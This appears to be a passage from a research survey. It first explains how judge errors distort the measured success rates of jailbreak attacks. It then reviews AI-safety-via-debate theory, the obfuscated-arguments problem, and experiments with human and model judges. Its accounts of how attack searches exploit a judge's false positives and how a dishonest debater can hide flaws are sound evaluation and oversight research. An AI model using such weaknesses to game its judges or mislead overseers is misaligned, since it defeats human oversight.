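If the true success rate α is 2% across 10,000 replies, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% flags 180 of the 200 real successes and 490 of the 9,800 other replies. The measured rate is then 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and 73% of the flagged replies are false alarms. The judge has to be more accurate when failures are rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which the true rate is 0.1% and an FPR of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false.

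Solving the equation for α gives a correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Here the result is (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval.

The correction is exact if the evaluator knows the two error rates, but in practice the evaluator estimates them from a labelled sample. Suppose that sample contains 900 harmless replies, of which the judge flagged 45. The 95% interval for the false positive rate is then about 3.6% to 6.4%, so a measured ASR of 6.7% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 3.6%. Narrowing the interval to half a percentage point either way would take about 7,300 labelled harmless replies. The formula also divides by the difference between TPR and FPR, so a small difference magnifies the error.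 Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking that difference before trusting any corrected figure.

The error rates must also come from replies like the ones in the test. On their labelled set, Maple and colleagues' panel of judges missed 16.4% of the violating replies and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. In the benchmark itself, the panel flagged 18.65% of replies to attacks. With these numbers, the formula gives a true success rate of −42%, which is impossible, so the panel's error rates must have differed between the labelled set and the benchmark. A likely reason is that the benchmark produced more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Maple and colleagues warn against reading their absolute rates as precise.

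An inaccurate judge can still show which of two targets is easier to attack if its error rates are the same for both. The expected gap between the measured success rates of targets A and B is then (TPR − FPR)(α_A − α_B), where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates and α is a target's true attack success rate. This gap is smaller than the true gap but has the same sign, as long as the judge flags real successes more often than other replies.

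If the judge's error rates differ between systems, the measured success rates can differ even when the true rates are the same. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two systems each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% on one system but 76% and 16% on the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Published results suggest that judges' error rates do vary. One team found that its judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. The HarmBench team found that success rates on its benchmark fell as targets wrote longer replies. Extra text at the end seldom makes a harmful reply harmless, so the judge's errors may well vary with length.

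### When a loop stops at the judge's first yes

Many searches keep trying until the judge flags a reply, then record the goal as achieved. A low error rate per reply can therefore produce a high error rate per goal. Suppose the target never misbehaves and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its replies. If the errors are independent and the search allows 50 attempts per goal, the chance of recording a false success on any given goal is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

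Stopping at the first reply the judge accepts also misses real successes. With the 2% success rate and the judge from the previous example, the loop would record a success on 97% of goals after up to 50 attempts. Only about 27% of those recorded successes would be real, so the loop would find a real success for 26% of the goals. If it made all 50 attempts on every goal, it would produce at least one real success for 64% of them, which is well below the 97% it reports but more than twice the 26% it finds.

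The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a target tends to answer the same request in similar ways. In the extreme case, the judge might wrongly score every reply to 5% of the goals as a success and make no errors on the rest. Its false positive rate would still be 5%, but a loop that only resamples would record false successes on just 5% of the goals, however many attempts it made. For such a loop, 92% is the upper limit, and the real figure depends on how unevenly the errors are spread across goals. A generator that learns from the verdicts can exceed that limit, because it can learn to produce the replies that the judge gets wrong.

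*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that a judge from the StrongREJECT benchmark had flagged, to check how many were real successes. The replies came from four open models under five kinds of attack. The paper then corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirmed. In the paper's main example, best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to the characters of a request and tries up to 10,000 versions, had the highest success rate of the attacks compared before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed.

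The paper is inconsistent about how common the false alarms were. It reports 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones but labels them 78% and 22%, when the counts give 22% and 78%. The counts are more plausible, since the paper later draws a balanced sample of 2,746 replies, which would need at least about 1,400 of each kind. If the counts are right, people confirmed only 22% of the flags.

On the balanced sample, four other judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. They would do better on a real run, because most replies there are plain refusals, which judges classify more accurately. The sample contains few of these because every reply in it had already been flagged. The result still applies to the replies where a judge's verdict matters most, and it supports the paper's advice to collect several flagged replies per goal before calling the goal achieved.

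### Eight judges, one set of replies

Judges that make few outright mistakes can still disagree about what counts as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harmfulness. Another 23 gave none, 23 adopted one from earlier work, and 18 left it to the judge model. Some papers combined approaches.

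Wan and colleagues then gave the same 1,040 replies to eight automated judges drawn from those papers. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B had each produced 520 of the replies, in response to harmful requests with GCG's added strings. The first author also labelled every reply by hand. The table gives the attack success rates according to each judge and the judge's agreement with the hand labels, measured by Cohen's κ, which is (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e). P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

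| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | κ | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | .69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | .79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | .65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | .21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | .65 | 16 | 16 |
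| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | .76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | .71 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | .81 | 9 | 8 |

Llama-3 was safer than Llama-2 according to the HarmBench classifier, but less safe according to OpenAI Moderation. Human labels showed little difference between the two models (p = .66). The difference found with OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the one found with the HarmBench classifier did not.

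The two judges made different errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 successes, and 14 of those were replies to requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation, which reads the reply without the request, flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the human labels didn't count. Of these, 32 matched a list of refusal phrases. Most of the 32 were refusals of requests about bombs or other weapons, and such refusals tend to mention the weapon.

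Some of the other disagreements are about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o judge treated it as parody. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. The GPT-4o judge that scored harm from 1 to 5 without stated criteria gave a success rate of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3, but 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

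Large differences between attacks persisted across judges. Wan and colleagues tested an attack that edits a model's internal activity to suppress refusals, and every judge scored it 58 to 91 percentage points above GCG. The choice of judge matters most when success rates are low or close together, as they usually are when a developer compares two well-defended models. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that, in another published set of results, changing the judge reversed which model appeared more vulnerable. A rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

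Wan and colleagues' experiment has considerable limits. One person supplied all the human labels, and another might have judged success differently. The two target models date from 2023 and 2024, and GCG succeeded so rarely that κ is based on only 48 successes. The exact rates probably don't apply to current models, but judges with different definitions of success will still disagree.

HarmBench and StrongREJECT, both from 2024, each provide a fixed judge to standardise scoring across studies. HarmBench's classifier checks whether the reply is an unambiguous example of the requested behaviour. StrongREJECT scores refusal separately from the quality of the harmful help, so that an empty "yes" scores lower than working instructions. Using the same judge removes one source of variation between studies, but the judge's errors can still differ between target models, as the HarmBench classifier's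 results on the two Llama models show.

### How far the remedies go

The easiest remedy is a written criterion that specifies how much compliance counts as success and whether the reply has to be capable of causing harm. Under Wan and colleagues' rule for the human labels, steps towards a weapon counted even if they wouldn't work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly mislead someone. Both kinds of GPT-4o judge matched the human labels more closely when their prompts stated criteria, although the prompts differed in other ways too.

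Maple and colleagues use a more elaborate criterion, scoring each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and again on whether it gives practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either scale is a violation. Nine reviewers who tried the criterion on 40 replies agreed well on the final verdict (0.88) but less well on the two scores (0.54 and 0.63). Written rules therefore help reviewers reach the same verdict, though their reasons may differ. One reviewer then labelled the rest of the 859 replies.

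The labelled sample has to cover each target and each attack method. By Wan and colleagues' counts, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 successes on Llama-2 (77%) but 10 of 26 on Llama-3 (38%). Pooling the labels and correcting both models with the average error rates would give estimates of 6.9% for Llama-2 and 2.4% for Llama-3, whereas the human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%. The correction would nearly double a gap in the uncorrected scores that the human labels don't support. Fiedler found the same problem with judges that graded biology answers, where applying one model's error rates to both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

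Correcting each side of the comparison separately is safer but still imprecise. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), this correction reduced the measured difference between two test conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, while the difference based on the main rater's labels was 7.0. Fiedler's simulations support using a different estimator instead, which starts from the success rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it by how much the judge's flag rate differs between that sample and the full test. This estimator requires labels for every model but is more stable when the judge is weak.

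When successes are rare, reading the flagged replies can be simpler. In a run of 1,000 attempts with 67 flags, a person can check all 67 and might confirm 18. Successes that the judge missed are harder to find. If the person also reads 300 random unflagged replies and finds no successes, about 1% of the 933 unflagged replies could still be successes, or about nine more.

How much a majority vote improves on a single judge depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges each have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and their errors are independent, a majority vote has a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 0.7%. If they all misclassify the same replies, the vote is no better than one judge. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that real panels are often closer to the second case. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.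 When all the other judges had misclassified a reply, the remaining one was much less accurate than usual.

Khandelwal's AdversaBench shows how agreement between judges can mislead. Three language models voted on whether a reply had failed its task, and a fourth settled split votes. Each pair of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of replies, yet κ was between −0.05 and −0.11. Nearly all the replies were failures, so judges voting at random with the same frequencies would have agreed about as often. In the 45 saved results, the three judges cast a total of seven votes to pass a reply, and no two judges passed the same reply. The votes still helped locate doubtful cases, since the panel split on 33% of the replies to prompts with exact instructions and on none of the replies to reasoning prompts.

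AdversaBench can't show whether the panel's verdicts were right, because nobody compared them with independent human labels. It tested failures to follow instructions, not harmful replies. Llama 3.3 70B both wrote attacks and was on the panel, and GPT-4o-mini both wrote the later attacks and broke the panel's ties.

Using a separate judge for the final count can reduce the false successes that occur when a search exploits its own judge. In the example where the loop's judge wrongly recorded a success against a safe model on 92% of goals, suppose a second judge reviews the replies where the loop stopped. If the second judge has a false positive rate of 5% and its errors are unrelated to the first judge's, the false success rate falls to 4.6%. If it repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, the rate is still above 46%. The second judge also can't recover real successes that the loop missed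 by stopping early, so the loop should complete all its attempts and the second judge should score every reply.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) used one judge to build its attacks on AI agents and another to count the final successes. To audit both judges, people read equal numbers of judged successes and judged failures and checked the agent's record for the attack's intended effect, such as a completed action. They agreed with 94% of the first judge's verdicts and 98% of the second's, and in every disagreement the judge had counted a failed attack as a success. Agreement this high is easier to reach when an attack leaves a visible trace than when a judge has to decide whether a paragraph is harmful and has no such record to check.

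## How to run a debate before a judge, and when its verdict helps

Judges tend to be more reliable when they have something definite to check, such as a record of what an agent did. When a question is too large or too technical for the judge, debate can narrow it to a single point that the judge can check.

### Why a short debate could settle a long question

Irving and colleagues measured the power of debate with complexity classes, which group questions by the computing resources needed to answer them. They modelled the judge as a program that can answer questions in the class P, for which the number of steps needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. An adviser who supplies evidence lets the judge answer questions in NP, whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to check, like the solution to a sudoku.

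Debate adds an opponent. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on question q after debater A has said x and debater B has replied y. A's answer stands if A can make a statement that survives every possible reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

More turns extend the pattern to ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ and so on. If the number of turns can grow as a power of the question's length, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. One example is how to play Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

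The judge needs to see so little because a debate follows a single line of argument. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, A recommends a holiday in Alaska and B recommends Bali. A objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and B replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The debaters stay with the objection that decides the matter, so the judge doesn't have to compare beaches or temperatures. If A now switches to Hawaii, A loses, because Bali was enough to rebut Alaska.

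The disputed invoices from the first section show how much work this can save. With 1,024 invoices, the dispute narrows to 512, then to 256, and after ten halvings to a single invoice. The judge checks ten additions and the amount on that invoice, instead of doing the 1,023 additions needed to total them all. About a million invoices would take twenty halvings.

The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters play optimally, always finding the best available move however much computing it takes. In the invoice dispute, B has to know the correct total of any group that A might name. That is easy for 1,024 invoices but impossible for 2^100, and the theorem assumes debaters who can do it even then. It also assumes that the judge gets the last small question right. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies.

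"AI safety via debate" reports one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the pixels revealed to it. Two programs that could see the whole image each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but when the debaters chose the six pixels, the truthful one won 88.9% of the time. It won only 74.4% of the time when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and could win with any wrong one. Making debaters commit to an answer at the start therefore helps. The experiment favoured the truthful debater more than most debates would, because neither side could lie about a pixel.

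### When neither side can find the flaw

Suppose B knows from a bank statement that the invoice total is wrong but has no time to add up the invoices. If A's error is in a single invoice, B has to guess the right half ten times in a row to reach it, a 1 in 1,024 chance. If B ends up at any other invoice, A's figure is correct and A wins.

Some questions are too hard for any debater. Suppose a 600-digit number isn't prime, which fast tests can show without finding its factors. Debater A claims that it is prime, and splits this into two claims, that it has no factor in the lower half of the range from 2 to its square root and none in the upper half. At least one of these claims must be false. To say which, debater B would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and no known method can find this on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. B can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere.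 A dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct proof, so the judge can't tell the two cases apart, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

One reply is to make A write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater beats an opponent with unlimited computing power, while using little more computation than it takes to solve the problem. The human judge answers a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is. In the invoice example, A would write down the running total after each invoice, B would repeat the additions and point to the first wrong line, and the judge would check that line. The proofs also cover judges whose answers vary at random, though the honest side then wins with high probability rather than certainty.

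These protocols assume that the full argument exists in a form that a careful person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this assumption can fail. A model may reach its answer by a short computation that people can't follow, while the version they can follow is too long for the model to write out. The natural workaround is to break the short computation into parts and explore only one branch, but then a flaw can again stay hidden in the debate.

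*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the branches but changes B's role. A, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. B, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and no longer has to identify which one is false. A then picks a subclaim and argues that B's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the factoring example, B could give each half of the range a 50% chance of containing no factor. A would have to identify which probability is wrong and in which direction, but A can't locate the factor either. A therefore gains nothing from a flaw that neither side can find. The proof shows that B can always produce probabilities that A can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more compute than A does.

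In return, an honest A must have a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. As a rough illustration, suppose a conclusion holds only if twenty independent steps all hold. If each step has a probability of 99%, the conclusion has a probability of 82%, but at 95% per step it drops to 36%. B could defeat a correct argument of this kind by slightly lowering the probability of every step. A conclusion that needs only a majority of the twenty steps would be almost certain at either figure.

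Where no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true claims along with false ones. Its protection against accepting false claims doesn't depend on stability, but it may be of little use on questions that only unstable arguments can settle. The July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the main theorem by defining stability through the individual (marginal) probabilities of the subclaims, where an earlier version used conditional probabilities.

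According to the 2025 paper, obfuscation emerged naturally when people held debates in a 2020 experiment. How often it would arise in debates between current models is unknown, because the experiments described below use simpler debates and don't test either protocol.

Classic theorems show how a single powerful prover can convince a weak checker, but the main ones fail when the checker relies on a black box such as human judgement. The 2023 protocols therefore use two competing provers (the debaters). *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies what a single prover can achieve in the same setting.

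### Choices in setting up a debate

Debaters can argue for assigned answers or choose their own. Assigned answers guarantee a disagreement, but one side has to argue for something false. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) assigned a true statement to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and a false statement to another. It required each debater to keep to a consistent position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have expressed the same view in different words. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let one model answer a question and a second model, the critic, agree or disagree. This is closer to how a company would review an assistant's work, but it means that some debates contain no disagreement.

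If the debaters take turns, the one who goes second can answer the other's latest argument, and judges may favour that side. To avoid this, both can write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. The judge still has to read one of them first, so Carro and colleagues ran each of their 100 debates in both orders. A verdict that changes with the order suggests that the judge didn't base it on the arguments.

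For a single verdict, an answer and one independent critique may be enough. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first response reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who saw the full debate. Letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy in a preliminary test. Further rounds could still be useful when developers train the debaters.

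How good a debate looks depends most on the baseline it is compared with. In consultancy, the experimenter usually chooses which answer the adviser argues for, and picks a wrong one half the time. A judge who always trusts the adviser is therefore right 50% of the time, which is worse than most people would do by trusting a real assistant. Open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it believes, is a harder baseline to beat. Two simpler baselines are the judge's answer without help and the model's answer without a judge.

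It is easy to forget to compare the judge's accuracy with that of the model's direct answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gave 192 people difficult questions in law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Each person could talk to a language model that had answered three of their four questions correctly when asked directly. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers, so the rise alone doesn't show that supervision succeeded.

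A debate also uses more computing than a single adviser. To check whether this explained their results, Elasky and colleagues gave some judges two independent advisers instead of one. On the programming tasks, these judges still did worse than judges who saw a debate. The researchers did not run this check on their logic puzzles.

### What judges have gained from debate

Early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about long texts that were hidden from the judge. Debate helped both human and model judges, and people without expert knowledge reached up to 88% accuracy. That year, Kenton and colleagues gave model judges the same information as the debaters and found that debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. Debaters can help with a hidden text by quoting it, so better accuracy in that setting is weak evidence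 that debate helps a judge reason better.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people with strong prior views. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims about the disease as true or false. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, or one copy acted as a consultant. Both kinds of adviser received relevant sources to cite. The table shows the judges' accuracy in percent over 448 sessions of each kind:

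| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its lead over consultancy among mainstream judges was larger, at 15 points, because consultancy lowered their accuracy. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. Among sceptics, debate's final lead of 4.7 points over consultancy was not statistically significant.

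Elasky and colleagues tested model judges on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2's visual logic puzzles, all of which have known answers. The judge saw a problem and a proposed answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table shows the share of problems each model solved alone, the gain from debate over open consultancy, and how often the judge did its own checking. The last two columns cover only correct verdicts.

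| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain in macro-F1, points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
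| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more robust estimate. The gains for the last two pairings were not statistically significant.

Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the objection without testing it. For example, a critic might object that a program fails on an empty list. A judge that traces the program on that input can learn something even if the critic is often wrong, but a judge that only notes the objection has to decide whom to believe.

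Where debate helped, it did so mainly by leading judges to accept fewer wrong answers. The share they accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected hardly changed. The gap between the two models' solve rates did not predict the gain. The gap was about 9 points both for the Qwen pairing that gained and for the gpt-oss pairing that didn't.

The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two. It also gave the critic no reason to mislead. Judges that gained from debate ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score, so they had learned to use a better-informed critic that was free to give its own answer. The experiment didn't test whether they could resist a deceptive critic, which matters more for safety.

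Carro and colleagues made one side argue for a false statement. Their topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

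The 16-point rise is encouraging but easy to overstate. The debate group started below 50%, so guessing at random the second time would have raised its score by almost 9 points on average. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which puts the 95% interval around 57.6% at about 48% to 68%, and that range includes the 50% expected from guessing. Debate clearly corrected more people than it misled, but it did not make them dependable judges.

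The judges' confidence helped somewhat in deciding which verdicts to trust. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% among those who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of the verdicts met that threshold. A company could accept the verdicts that meet such a threshold and send the rest to an expert.

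Model judges gave mixed results. Carro and colleagues tested them as they were and also with a prompt that gave them a true or false general belief about the topic. The table shows their accuracy in percent before and after debate, with statistically significant changes in bold:

| Judge | Before → after, no added belief | Before → after, added belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | **84.9 → 90.4** | 51.5 → 52.5 |
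| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | **50.3 → 60.1** |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | **53.8 → 60.9** |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 52.3 → 50.8 |

Three small open models also became less accurate without an added belief, and one of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Why two studies disagree about model judges

Rahman and colleagues were much more optimistic about model judges. In their study, debate beat consultancy for every kind of judge. GPT-4o scored 69.8% after a debate, about the same as human judges. It scored 78.5% when it adopted a persona with a particular background and beliefs and the debaters knew that persona.

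The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Rahman and colleagues compared model judges after debate with model judges after consultancy, while Carro and colleagues also measured them beforehand. In Carro and colleagues' tests without an added belief, Claude Sonnet 4 started at about 85% and finished at 79.0% after debate and 76.6% after consultancy. Debate did slightly better than consultancy, but neither helped. Without a starting measurement, Rahman and colleagues can't tell whether debate helps a model judge or only harms it less than a consultant who is wrong half the time.

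The debaters also had different information. Rahman and colleagues gave theirs sources to cite, so the judge could learn something new from a debate. In their main test, GPT-4o was both debater and judge, so any advantage the debaters had came from those sources rather than from greater ability. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no such sources, and the facts were probably already in the judges' training data. The high starting scores of judges without an added belief suggest that they had little left to learn.

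The added beliefs also had different effects. Carro and colleagues' prompts often overrode what the judges knew. Claude Sonnet 4, when given a false belief, answered only 13% of questions correctly before the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest this may explain why their judges did worse than Rahman and colleagues' personas. They also told the judge both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, so some judges may have stuck to a false belief because they were following instructions.

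Together, the two studies support using debate when the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks. They give little reason to expect debate to help a model judge that already knows the relevant facts.

### Confirmation bias

Irving and colleagues worried from the start that people might believe what they want to hear. If A opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, B's best reply may rest on premises that the judge rejects. The judge could then pick the wrong winner even though B argued well.

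In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants were biased towards the model's answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first read a model-written argument for each of the two possible answers, and the other half went straight to the conversation. The odds that participants gave to the model's answer typically rose about threefold if they had read the arguments and about fivefold if they had not.

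Reading both sides therefore made people less likely to defer to the model. It also made them more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong, although this finding comes from an exploratory analysis. It did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, and their stated probabilities matched the results less well than the other group's. Two-sided arguments may be most useful where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

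Debate can also strengthen a judge's bias. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges given a true belief from 91.4% to 93.4% and lowered the accuracy of those given a false one from 13.1% to 8.1%. Both groups moved towards the belief they started with, but average accuracy hardly changed, so the effect would not show in the average. An evaluator can detect it by recording each judge's answer before the debate and reporting separately how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

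### Juries

Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several judges as one remedy. As with the panels that score attacks, a vote adds less when judges share errors, and it helps only if the judges are right more often than not. In Carro and colleagues' study, people were right 57.6% of the time after a debate. With independent judges of that accuracy, a majority of three would be right 61% of the time and a majority of seven 66%. Before the debate, the same people were right 41.3% of the time. At that accuracy, a majority of three would be right 37% of the time and a majority of seven 32%.

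Carro and colleagues compared several ways of combining human judges' verdicts. A simple vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the vote by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. They calculated these votes from answers already collected in the other experiments, so the results are not separate confirmation that debate works. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups that talked for three to ten minutes after the debate. Putting one person in a discussion with two language models did not significantly help either.

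Juries of models did worse. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each given different beliefs, gained no significant accuracy from debate and voting, and panels of seven did no better. When the panels had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The minority tended to give in whether or not it was right. In panels of three that did not need a consensus, judges who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while judges who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time.

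With seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while with seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole benefit. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels. Until someone does, a sensible design is to use different models and collect their verdicts separately, without asking them to agree.

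### How large a gap the judge can bridge

Debate is meant for debaters that are more capable than the judge, so its value depends on how well it works as that gap grows. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this in four games, including debate. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often the stronger player will win. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap, but success rates fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger.

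Debate also doesn't help when the gap between debaters and judge is very small, because a critic that knows no more than the judge has nothing to add, as the two pairings without gains suggest. Carro and colleagues propose that debate works best with an intermediate gap. Their small open judges may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to benefit. They call this explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly. Human judges presumably had the largest gap and still improved, which doesn't fit the pattern well.

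A team can check for these problems before it relies on a debate. On questions with known answers, it can measure how well the judge does alone, the critic does alone, and the judge does after reading the critic. It can also read a sample of verdicts to see whether the judge tested the critic's claims. If the critic is no better than the judge, or the judge only repeats the critic, debate is unlikely to be worth running. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test only uses questions that somebody can already answer. The gap between critic and judge is likely to be wider on the questions for which people most need debate.

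## Debate without a judge: when models discuss and vote

Several models can also discuss a question among themselves and settle it by a vote, with no judge. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out this procedure, known as multi-agent debate:

1. Several copies of a model answer the question independently.
2. Each copy reads the others' answers and reasoning, then writes an updated answer.
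3. Step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. If the copies still disagree, the most common answer wins.

Debaters defend opposite answers so that a less capable judge can choose between them. Models on a panel can change sides at any time, and they discuss the question to make the panel's own answer more accurate. Success in one setting is therefore weak evidence of success in the other.

Three copies of ChatGPT that discussed their answers over two rounds got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 69.0% for a vote without discussion. On GSM8K, discussion scored 85%, a single answer 77% and a vote 81%, so discussion's 4-point lead over the vote was about as large as the reported error on each score. In some examples, every copy began with a wrong answer and the discussion still ended with the right one, which can't happen in a vote on the first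 answers. But the vote apparently used one answer per copy, so discussion would have used at least twice as many model calls.

### The same budget spent on independent answers

Self-consistency means sampling several independent answers from one model and taking the most common. A discussion should beat it on the same budget to justify the trouble. Matching the number of calls still favours discussion, because an agent that reads its peers' answers processes more text per call. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out a match in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With K agents and T rounds, including the independent first round, a discussion uses as many tokens as

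KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers. Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in one independent call, and each agent reads only its peers' latest answers. Five agents make 15 calls in three rounds, but if r is one half, they use the tokens of 35 independent answers.

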